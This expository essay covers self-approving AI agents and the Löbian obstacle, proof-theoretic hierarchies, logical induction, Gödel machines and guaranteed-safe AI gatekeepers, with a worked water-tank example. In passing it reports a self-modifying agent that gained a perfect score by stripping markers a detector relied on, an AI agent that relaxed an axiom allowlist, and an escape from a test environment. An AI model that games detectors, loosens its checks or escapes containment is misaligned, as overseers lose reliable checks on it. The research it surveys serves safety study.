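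A checker that accepted "T is consistent" as an axiom would fail the fidelity test. If T is consistent, Level 1 cannot prove that statement, so the checker would prove something new and the fidelity claim would be false.

The test also excludes some changes that would add no theorems. Consider a checker that accepts φ whenever it receives a T-proof of "T proves φ". If T proves no false Σ₁ statements, then φ has a proof in T, so the new rule adds no theorems. But to approve the checker, T would have to prove, among other things, "if T proves that T proves 0 = 1, then T proves 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves "T proves 0 = 1", which it cannot do because that is a false Σ₁ statement. Milawa's method therefore cannot approve a checker that relies on T-proofs about what T can prove, and an agent that wants to trust its successor's reasoning faces the same obstacle.

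## Agents that must approve their successors

An agent that acts only when it can prove its action safe may want to build a successor that reasons better than it does. It must first prove that the successor will be safe, without knowing what the successor will do. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that such an agent cannot approve even a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle because it follows from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

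The simplest remedy is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. If the guarantee is that the system never does X, each agent needs only one axiom more than its successor, and theories weaker than ZFC∞ are enough for any number of generations fixed in advance. A chain with no last generation is harder to justify. Designers can avoid the problem altogether by making every successor submit its actions to the same proof checker.

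### Where the approval fails

Suppose an agent controls the valve from the earlier examples, and let G be the claim that the valve never opens beyond 100 percent, whatever controls it later. The agent takes an action b only if T proves "if b, then G". If it finds no proof, it closes the valve for good. Building a successor is one of its possible actions. To approve a successor with the same rule, the agent would have to prove the following in T:

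1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves "if b, then G". Otherwise it closes the valve for good.
2. If T proves "if b, then G", then b does lead to G.
3. Therefore G holds whatever the successor does.

The agent can prove line 1 by inspecting the successor's code. Line 2 is the reflection principle for T, which T cannot prove because of Löb's theorem. By that theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T also proves φ itself.

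Write □φ for "T proves φ". The proof needs three facts about T, which hold for any theory with enough arithmetic:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because it can check the proof.
- **D2.** T proves that □(φ → χ) and □φ together imply □χ, because one can join the two proofs.
- **D3.** T proves that □φ implies □□φ. This is D1 carried out inside T.

By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "□ψ → φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

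1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → □φ, from line 3 by D3.
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, because line 5 is equivalent to ψ.
7. □ψ, from line 6 by D1.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

If φ is 0 = 1, this is Gödel's second theorem. If φ is "if b, then G", T can justify trusting the successor about b only if T already proves that b is safe. The agent would have to find a safety proof for everything the successor might do, which defeats the purpose of building a better reasoner. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the name "Vingean principle" for the requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

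Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same obstacle in agents that maximize expected utility. Their agent has a fallback policy and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if T proves that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent needs reflection for such statements. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make that fallback the worst possible policy.

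T would be inconsistent if it included its own reflection principle. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Waiting therefore seems fine, but every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button.

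### What one generation costs

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory T′ if T proves that the theorems the successor relies on are true. A computer can check whether the successor takes a given action, so "if b, then G" is a Π₁ statement whenever G is. T therefore needs to prove only that the Π₁ theorems of T′ are true, and the axiom "T′ is consistent" is exactly strong enough for this. The earlier argument that a consistent theory proves no false Π₁ statements needs only elementary arithmetic (EA), so T can carry it out. Conversely, if all Π₁ theorems of T′ are true, T′ does not prove 0 = 1, so T′ is consistent.

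The first agent therefore needs one consistency axiom for each generation of successors. Let PA₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), and let PAₖ₊₁ be PAₖ with the added axiom "PAₖ is consistent". To have five generations of successors, the last of which uses PA, the first agent has to start with PA₅.

| Agent | Its theory | What its successor may use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | PA₅ | PA₄ |
| Successor 1 | PA₄ | PA₃ |
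| Successor 2 | PA₃ | PA₂ |
| Successor 3 | PA₂ | PA₁ |
| Successor 4 | PA₁ | PA |
| Successor 5 | PA | Only weaker theories, such as primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) |

The original agent's approval covers all five generations because G concerns everything that happens later, and building the next successor needs a proof, like any other action. The fifth successor can still install ordinary programs that PA proves safe, such as the valve controller.

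These steps are tiny compared with the differences in strength between the theories in the table. Adding a true Π₁ axiom does not change a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, so PA₅ still has the ordinal ε₀. ATR₀, two places above PA in the table, proves that every PAₙ is consistent. A system that replaced itself every second for a century would go through about 3.2 billion generations, and one can write down PA₃₂₀₀₀₀₀₀₀₀ in a few lines. Accepting these theories also takes little extra trust. Anyone who believes that the axioms of PA are true should conclude that PA is consistent, so the axioms of PA₁ are true as well, and so on.

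Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar chain that ends with ZFC. Each step adds the uniform reflection principle, which covers statements of every form. They find the chain unsatisfactory because an agent that starts with the seventh theory, T₇, can rewrite itself only seven times. But the choice of seven is arbitrary, and they note that ZFC with one strongly inaccessible cardinal proves every theory in the chain consistent, so an agent at the level of ZFC∞ could start arbitrarily high in the chain.

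A guarantee that a program eventually answers every request is a Π₂ statement, so it requires a stronger axiom for each generation. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, call a theory n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πₙ statement. They recall that this is equivalent to the truth of all its Πₙ₊₁ theorems. To trust a successor's Π₂ theorems, an agent therefore still needs only one axiom, which states that the successor's theory is 1-consistent.

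### Turing's progressions

The original agent doesn't have to decide in advance how many generations will follow. It can use PA_ω, which contains the axioms of every PAₙ, and choose n when it builds its first successor. That successor uses PAₙ, so the descent reaches PA after at most n more steps. The original agent could also start from PA_ω₊₁ or a theory indexed by a larger ordinal, but the descent would still end, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

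Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939, and Solomon Feferman extended them in 1962 by adding reflection principles instead of consistency statements. Turing proved that every true Π₁ statement has a proof by stage ω + 1. His proof depends on a trick in how one describes ω, so it does not show that a self-improving agent could reach any truth about safety.

For a Π₁ statement φ, Turing's description of ω lists the stages 0, 1, 2, … as long as no counterexample to φ is found. If one were found, the description would list stage ω + 1 instead, so the theory at stage ω would contain its own consistency statement and be inconsistent. The theory at stage ω + 1 has the consistency of stage ω as an axiom, so it proves φ.

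An agent gains nothing from this, because the description is a description of ω only if φ is true. The agent would already have to know φ to know that the theory deserves trust. *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (2022) points out that a standard way of describing ordinals would single out one series of theories, but nobody has found such a standard.

### Chains without a last generation

An agent that should run indefinitely would need an endless chain of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. The chain cannot return to an earlier theory, because that theory could then combine the consistency proofs into a proof of its own consistency. It can, however, descend forever. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a chain that he and Paul Christiano found at a workshop in December 2013. The theory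 Tₙ consists of PA and one axiom:

if n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can decide whether n encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. It remains to show that the theories themselves are consistent.

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has no effect, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. It follows that Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA₁, and T₀ to PAₙ, which is consistent.
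2. ZFC can carry out this argument. It therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
3. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because each theory proves the next one consistent and, if the next one were inconsistent, would prove that as well. Fallenstein concludes that agents can use this chain for Π₁ goals such as "do not destroy the world", if a computer could check whether the world still exists at a given time.

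The agents in the chain cannot prove that the chain works as a whole. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed this for every computable chain of consistent theories that extend PA. Suppose PA proves that each Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent, and let φ be the statement "every Tₙ is inconsistent". If PA proves φ, then each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is both consistent and inconsistent, so every Tₙ is inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so T₀ is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that every theory in the chain is consistent.

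Fallenstein's chain therefore requires people to supply the missing assumption that ZFC is consistent. That is a modest requirement, but some kinds of guarantee do not allow an endless chain. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh found the main limits in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018).

| What each agent trusts | Example from earlier | Is there an endless chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Π₁ theorems | The valve never opens beyond 100 percent | Yes |
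| Π₂ theorems | The program answers every request | Yes |
| Π₃ theorems | Training converges with probability one | Not one that a program can list |
| Π¹₁ theorems | The expected running time is finite under every scheduler | No |

Łełyk and Walsh show that chains for Π₃ theorems exist if their definitions are allowed to be too complicated for any program to follow, but an agent could not use such chains. Engineers can instead add a convergence rate or a bound on the expected running time, which turns these guarantees into Π₁ statements, for which endless chains exist.

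### Trust from large cardinals

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a different approach, "parametric polymorphism", which keeps the same requirement for every generation. Each agent reasons about an unspecified number κ of remaining levels of trust. A participant in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the agent never learns anything about κ, so it can always approve another agent of the same kind.

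*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a version of this idea in the proof assistant HOL4. It starts with an ordinary reflection principle, which states that if a formal copy of higher-order logic inside HOL4 proves a statement φ, then φ is true. An earlier theorem showed that every statement provable in the copy is true in every model. The paper constructs a model in which the copied symbols refer to copies of the original objects. For each φ, about 1,800 lines of code produce a proof that φ is true in this model exactly when it is true outside it. The reflection principle follows from this equivalence and the earlier theorem.

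Building the model requires a strongly inaccessible cardinal, and φ must not mention it. Trusting proofs that assume n such cardinals requires n + 1 of them. Each generation therefore seems to need a much stronger assumption than a consistency statement, but that assumption justifies trust in theorems of almost every form. Fallenstein and Kumar say that their assumption is stronger than a model of higher-order logic needs.

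Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself. An update v has to come with a proof of this statement:

for every t, if t nested inaccessible cardinals exist, then v and its successors are safe for t updates.

The reflection principle converts a proof of this statement into the claim that, for every t, v is safe for t updates if t + 1 nested inaccessibles exist. If the current system is safe until it installs an update, and everything it can install is safe for t updates, then the current system is safe for t + 1 updates. So t + 1 inaccessibles are enough for t + 1 updates, and the current system satisfies the same condition that it imposes on v. This works because each approval uses one more inaccessible but leaves one fewer update to cover.

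The people who install the first version still need the cardinals to exist. ZFC∞ proves that enough of them exist for any fixed number of updates. Safety for every number of updates requires the single assumption that the cardinals exist for every t, which ZFC∞ cannot prove. Fallenstein and Kumar mention a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, as one way to get them all. An inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many other inaccessible cardinals below it would be enough.

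The implementation also exposed difficulties besides the strength of the axioms. *New paper* (2015), published by MIRI, where Fallenstein worked, reports problems that earlier theoretical work had not revealed. The most important came from the way HOL handles type variables. The next planned step was to build toy models of agents inside HOL.

### One checker for every generation

Fallenstein and Kumar also describe a simpler operating system that never lets an update change the replacement mechanism. Each update needs a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a comparison of the code confirms that the update keeps the same proof checker. The designers have to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its theorems are true.

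The same design works for agents. Each version may change anything except a gate, which carries out an action only if the action comes with a proof, in a fixed theory T, that it is safe and leaves the gate in place. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* proposed a rule of this kind and asked whether the agents' inability to ever improve their basic logic is too severe a drawback.

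Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because no agent has to prove that its successor's proofs are correct. For Π₁ safety claims, the designers need to assume only that T is consistent, however many generations follow, just as they would for a program that checks its own rewrites.

The drawback is smaller than it sounds, because a successor may reason in any way, with a stronger theory or no explicit theory, as long as it can produce a proof in T for each action. Milawa's method allows faster checkers that accept no new theorems. If T is as strong as ZFC∞, it is far stronger than the safety proofs in the earlier cases required. The designers can also replace T themselves if they find a safe and useful action that has no proof in T.

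A gate fails if the agent can act without it. It also rejects every action whose consequences nobody can describe precisely enough for a proof, and a stronger theory would not change that. One commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* prefers research that assumes a "fixed meta level" like this, arguing that the Löbian obstacle adds a lot of difficulty and that the part below the fixed level could still become very capable.

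Nik Weaver reached a similar restriction using a different method in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He adds to arithmetic a predicate for statements that a reasoner is entitled to assert. The resulting system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because "φ is assertible" does not imply φ in the system. An agent can therefore have a rule that permits any action whose success is assertible.

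Approving a successor is harder, because the first agent would have to affirm in advance every judgement the second might make. Weaver's solution is to allow the second agent "only to think, not to act", which could mean preventing a self-modifying machine from changing some of its code. For a safety case, though, assertibility is a weak substitute for truth. The valve's operator wants to know that the valve will stay below the limit, and can conclude this only by assuming that what is assertible is true.

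### Probabilities instead of proofs

The proof of Löb's theorem uses D1, D2, D3 and a self-referential sentence, so an agent can avoid the theorem by giving up one of these. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem also fails for reasoning with probabilities.

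Using probabilities does not remove every problem of this kind. An early system by Christiano and others used them to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects the system in almost the same form.

The most developed theory of this type is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. No efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor can meet this requirement without working out all the consequences of its beliefs.

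Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above p, it already gives that statement a probability of about p or more. For any computable function f, it also becomes confident, as the time n increases, that its theory has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n). Gödel's theorem allows this because the inductor can be highly confident of a statement without proving it.

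These results hold only in the limit. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor can have almost any beliefs early on, and the theorems give no useful bound on when it becomes reliable. A safety case would need a rate of convergence, as it would for training. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice.

Demski and colleagues use the word "tiling" for properties that an agent does not want to change in itself or its successors. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In the simplest version, the agent picks one policy for all situations at once, and the proof of tiling is almost trivial. If success depends only on what the agent does, any policy that involves self-modification has an equivalent without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an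 agent plans everything in advance and never has to trust a later decision.

A more realistic version chooses one action at a time. This can go wrong if two choices have to match. Suppose an agent has to press a green or red button twice, with no memory of the first press, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and it would then prefer to change its decision rule. The theorem therefore assumes that no such problem arises and that a self-modification can change only one other decision.

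The least plausible assumption is that the agent knows how valuable its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption by allowing an error that disappears on average as the agent learns, though an individual decision could still be disastrous.

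In these results, the agents compare expected values instead of proving that their successors are safe, so no theory has to grow stronger from one generation to the next. But the conclusion is also weaker, because an agent with a harmful goal could satisfy the theorem and keep that goal forever.

Logicians are still working on the original problem. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts provably safe successors but cannot prove itself safe, then restores its trust in itself with a slight change. According to the MATS mentor page *Abram Demski*, Demski now models human progress and AI progress as two logical inductors and asks when one should trust the other.

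### Gödel machines, with and without proofs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle applies to this machine too, because it cannot prove that a new version with the same theory would be reliable.

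The machine also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than carrying on as before. If its theory were inconsistent, the present machine might later "prove" that some arbitrary policy is good, and that policy could be the best one. The machine cannot rule this out without proving its theory consistent, so it cannot show that any rewrite would do strictly better.

Bill Hibbard raises a more practical objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A proof about the outside world has to start from assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they defend it for reasoning about the source code of a future version, where the facts are exact. Both points seem right, which suggests using proofs for what the code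 does and statistics for how the world responds.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, does not use proofs. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, while the language model behind it stays the same. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions, so a mediocre one can still be the starting point for a better one. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

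Tests can reward the wrong change. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted the agent to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers their detector relied on. A good score also does not show that a version will produce good successors. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber's group introduced later in 2025, therefore judges a version partly by how well its descendants perform.

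The Statistical Gödel Machine, also from 2025, accepts a change only if a statistical test shows an improvement, and it limits the total risk of error over all rounds. For example, the allowed chance of wrongly accepting a change could be 2.5% for the first proposal, 1.25% for the second, and half as much for each one after that, which keeps the total below 5% for any number of proposals. Suppose that, to be accepted, a change must raise the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on n new tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a change that brings no real improvement passes with probability at most e^(−n/200). Meeting the error limits then takes 738 tasks for the first proposal, 1,986 for the tenth and about 14,500 for the hundredth.

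Such a chain can continue forever without new axioms, but each generation needs more tests instead. The limit applies only to the average success rate on tasks like those in the tests, and only if each proposal gets new tests. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would have about an 87% chance of not appearing in 14,500 tests, so these tests could not support a claim that the valve never opens beyond 100 percent.

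## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals would have to prove

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the world. Like the gate that approves successor agents' actions, it would approve a plan only with a proof, typically of a claim such as "the probability of harm under this plan is at most p". Elementary arithmetic (EA) or a slightly stronger theory can prove most claims of this form. It is much harder to describe the world and the harm accurately enough for the proof to mean anything, and critics doubt that anyone can do this for the most serious risks.

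### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a guaranteed-safe AI system from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The paper sorts approaches to each component into levels, ordered by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

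| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
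| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8 the search also reports how much it has left to cover, and at level 9 it gives a sound bound. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the small program that checks the proof.

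A guarantee at the highest level for world models holds in every possible world, so it can't cover claims that depend on facts about a particular world. A check that limits a valve's setting to 100 percent qualifies because it concerns only the program's output. But whether an open valve floods a cellar depends on the pipes, so a guarantee that it won't requires a world model.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want proofs throughout society's infrastructure. Chips would run only "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would check similar proofs before a drone took off or a DNA synthesizer started. They expect AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code, since neural networks are too messy to verify, while people keep control of the specifications. They name ZFC as the foundation for the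 proofs, though it is far stronger than proving such claims normally requires.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be valuable behind a gatekeeper, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only that way. Rapid progress in AI changed the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped a competition for a specialized machine-learning team because he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

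Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools that help AI agents build formal models and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead, and applications will concentrate on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists open funding for verified security-critical components.

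Cybersecurity suits the method because computers are easier to model than hospitals or economies. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter.

### A two-hour plan for a water tank

Suppose an AI system proposes how to run a pump that fills a water tank for the next two hours. The harm to avoid is a flood, and the gatekeeper accepts a probability of at most 0.5%. At the start of each hour the level is either normal or high. It is normal at first, and the world model gives these probabilities for one hour:

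| Level | Pump speed | Floods | Becomes high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fast | 1/1,000 | 1/10 |
| High | Fast | 1/20 | – |
| High | Slow | 1/200 if the drain is open, 1/50 if it is closed | – |

An operator controls the drain, and the model assigns no probabilities to the operator's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every choice the operator could make.

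The plan is to pump fast in the first hour. In the second hour it pumps fast if the level is still normal and slowly if it is high. The verifier works backwards:

1. In the second hour, the worst-case probability of a flood is 0.001 from a normal level and 0.02 from a high one.
2. In the first hour, the tank floods with probability 0.001, becomes high with probability 0.1 and stays normal with probability 0.899.
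3. The total is 0.001 + 0.1 · 0.02 + 0.899 · 0.001 = 0.003899.

The bound is about 0.39%, so the gatekeeper approves the plan. If the plan pumped fast in both hours regardless of the level, the bound would be 0.69% and the gatekeeper would reject it. The numbers from steps 1 and 3 also form a certificate. It is a supermartingale of the kind used to bound the chance that a probabilistic program leaves a safe region, and anyone can check it by multiplying and adding a few fractions.

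The calculation assumes the model is right, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for this. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the model fails at some point in the two hours with probability up to 0.2%. Adding this to the 0.39% gives 0.59%, so the gatekeeper should have rejected the plan.

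Over longer periods the correction becomes much larger. With the same ε, the guaranteed probability that the model holds for a whole year of hourly steps is only 0.016%. To keep the yearly chance of a model error below 0.1%, ε would have to be about one in 8.8 million. Showing this by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 26 million independent hours without an error, or 3,000 years for one tank, however strong the axioms used in the proof.

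### How the claim determines the theory

The two-hour claim is a finite calculation that can be carried out in EA. The next table shows what changes when the gatekeeper has to prove a more ambitious claim.

| Claim | Logical form | Sufficient theory |
|---|---|---|
| The tank floods within two hours with probability at most p | Finite calculation | EA |
| The tank ever floods with probability at most p | Π₁ | EA, if the model has finitely many states |
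| The level follows a differential equation and never exceeds a limit | Π₁, if a computer can approximate the solution | Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), for proofs that use no more than WKL₀ |
| A learned model's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability one | Π₃, for rational data with finitely many outcomes per step | Peano arithmetic (PA), for convergence proofs in ACA₀ |
| The tank ever floods with probability at most p, even if the plan builds another AI | Π₁ | The gatekeeper's theory T, if T also checks the new AI's actions; otherwise T and an axiom that the new AI's theory is consistent |

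**No time limit.** The claim now says that for every n, the probability of a flood within n hours is at most p. It is false for the plan above if the second-hour rule continues forever, because each hour brings at least a 1/1,000 chance of a flood, and the tank will eventually flood with probability one. Suppose the plan instead switches the pump off for good as soon as the level is high, and a tank with its pump off cannot flood. The probability x of ever flooding then satisfies

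x = 1/1000 + (899/1000)x,

so x = 1/101, just under 1%. EA can check this, as it can for any model with finitely many states and rational probabilities. The practical limit is size, since a model with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states. If a model has infinitely many states, any given theory will miss some true claims, as it does for programs.

**Differential equations.** Let x be the water level in percent, and suppose the pump adds 1.8 percentage points a minute while the drain removes x/50. Then

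x′ = 1.8 − x/50.

At x = 95 the right side is −0.1, so the level is falling there and can never rise past 95. That inequality covers every moment, and it still holds if the inflow varies unpredictably between 0 and 1.8. A more complicated proof might rely on Peano's theorem that solutions exist, but WKL₀ proves that theorem, so PRA would still be enough for the conclusion.

As in training, a proof that a learned model will converge, with no bound on how fast, does not show how accurate the model is now, and a verifier guaranteed to be right only in the long run may be wrong today. A convergence theorem also has to assume something about the data, often that one of the models the learner considers is true. Nobody can prove from axioms that this assumption holds for a real physical system such as a tank.

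**A plan that builds another AI.** If the new AI's actions must pass the same gatekeeper, Löb's theorem is no obstacle, as with successor agents. But the gatekeeper must also track the total risk. If it allowed each later plan a separate 0.5% risk, the limit on their combined risk would soon be too high to be useful.

### Four places where a proved plan can fail

Kang and Kim's four conditions show what could still go wrong with the tank after the gatekeeper has approved a correct-looking proof.

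- The verifier must be sound. For the two-hour plan it only has to handle fractions correctly, though even the kernels of proof assistants have had bugs.
- The theory must be consistent. Here it is EA, which hardly anyone doubts.
- The definitions must be adequate. If "flood" means that the sensor reads more than 100, a broken sensor could prevent a flood on paper.
- The model must fit the deployed system. Someone may have replaced the pump with a more powerful one.

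A proof in another theory could support the first two conditions, but Kang and Kim treat the other two as a different kind of question. Many proofs can share a verifier, a theory and a set of definitions, but each deployment needs a new check of the fit between model and system, and attackers will also look for mismatches. No derivation can reveal a bad fit, because within the proof the symbol for the pump stands for this pump by definition.

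Kang and Kim count the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment as a failure of the fourth condition, because the deployed system could do something missing from the tested model of it.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Proof assistants offer plenty of recent evidence about the third condition. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that Lean's kernel "only checks proofs, not statements". AI systems now produce many formal statements, and some do not mean what their readers think.

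In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of a leading AI translator's formal versions of graduate-level analysis theorems differed in meaning from the originals. One example is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the translation omits the condition that the set is not empty, the statement is false. This error is fairly harmless because Lean will never accept a proof of the false statement.

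A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can be proved. The theorem is that some point x has a value at least as large as the value at every other point y. Swapping the order of the quantifiers gives "for every y there is an x whose value is at least as large", which is trivial, since x can be y itself. A specification for the tank could go wrong in the same way. "Some plan avoids a flood whatever the operator does" is a useful guarantee. Swapping the order gives "whatever the operator does, some plan avoids a flood", and choosing that plan might require knowing in advance what the operator will do.

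The names of formal definitions can also mislead. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes a hypothetical library in which "IsPrime" means "prime and greater than 3". The library could correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but a reader who trusted the name would think the theorem also covered 2 and 3.

*ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of Lean proofs, found problems with functions that return a default value where mathematicians would leave them undefined. In Lean, for instance, dividing by zero gives 0. If a specification estimates the flood rate as the number of floods divided by the number of hours observed, the estimate is 0 when no hours have been observed, and Lean will confirm that it is below any positive limit.

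*Algebraic World Model* (2026) comes closest to testing a gatekeeper. The researchers deliberately put errors into formal models of games and proofs about them. The Lean-based procedure caught all 12 invalid certificates and all three mismatches between the Python and Lean versions of a model. A separate audit flagged all six theorems that were true only because their assumptions could never hold or because they covered no starting states. But the procedure caught none of the errors in the models' rules, and none of the six theorems that were valid but were about the wrong goal or the wrong version of a model.

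Listing the axioms behind a theorem does not solve the problem either. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) explains that the list omits assumptions stated as hypotheses in the theorem. In that project, an AI agent once relaxed the list of permitted axioms, though another audit detected the change within 14 minutes.

*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) argues that a trivially true condition inside a proof does no harm if the kernel is sound and the final theorem has no extra hypotheses. The paper responds to a critic who objected that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis used such a condition. Readers need to examine the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, but they can leave the proof to the checker.

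That can still be a lot of reading. Xena's blog post reports that the statement of one AI-written theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. The post also reports that about 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean files from October 2026 do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI never said they did, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it.

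Ammann expects the same shift in safety work. As AI systems take over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people need better tools for auditing those. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking AI systems for cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. For the tank, a case with a broken sensor would show whether "flood" refers to the water or to the reading. The method helps only with cases that a person or an AI thinks of.

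### Can a world model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof about the physical world applies only to a simplified description of it. Engineers had a formal guarantee for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. A model also needs data about the present state of the world, and nobody has detailed enough data for something like a human body. Even with a perfect proof, a buyer cannot easily tell whether a given machine is the one the proof describes.

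Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of these points but drew a different conclusion. He wrote that formal methods are still rare, but that over the next decade people will face much more powerful adversaries and AI will become much better at mathematics. The second prediction has held up well. However, better mathematical ability helps most with finding proofs, and Dickson's doubts concern the models those proofs rely on.

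Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model does not have to be exact, as long as every claim in it is true. For example, a model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. The tank model likewise remains valid if the true chance of a flood at the high level is 1/300 instead of 1/50. This also answers part of the objection about missing data, because the model can allow for every state the system might be in.

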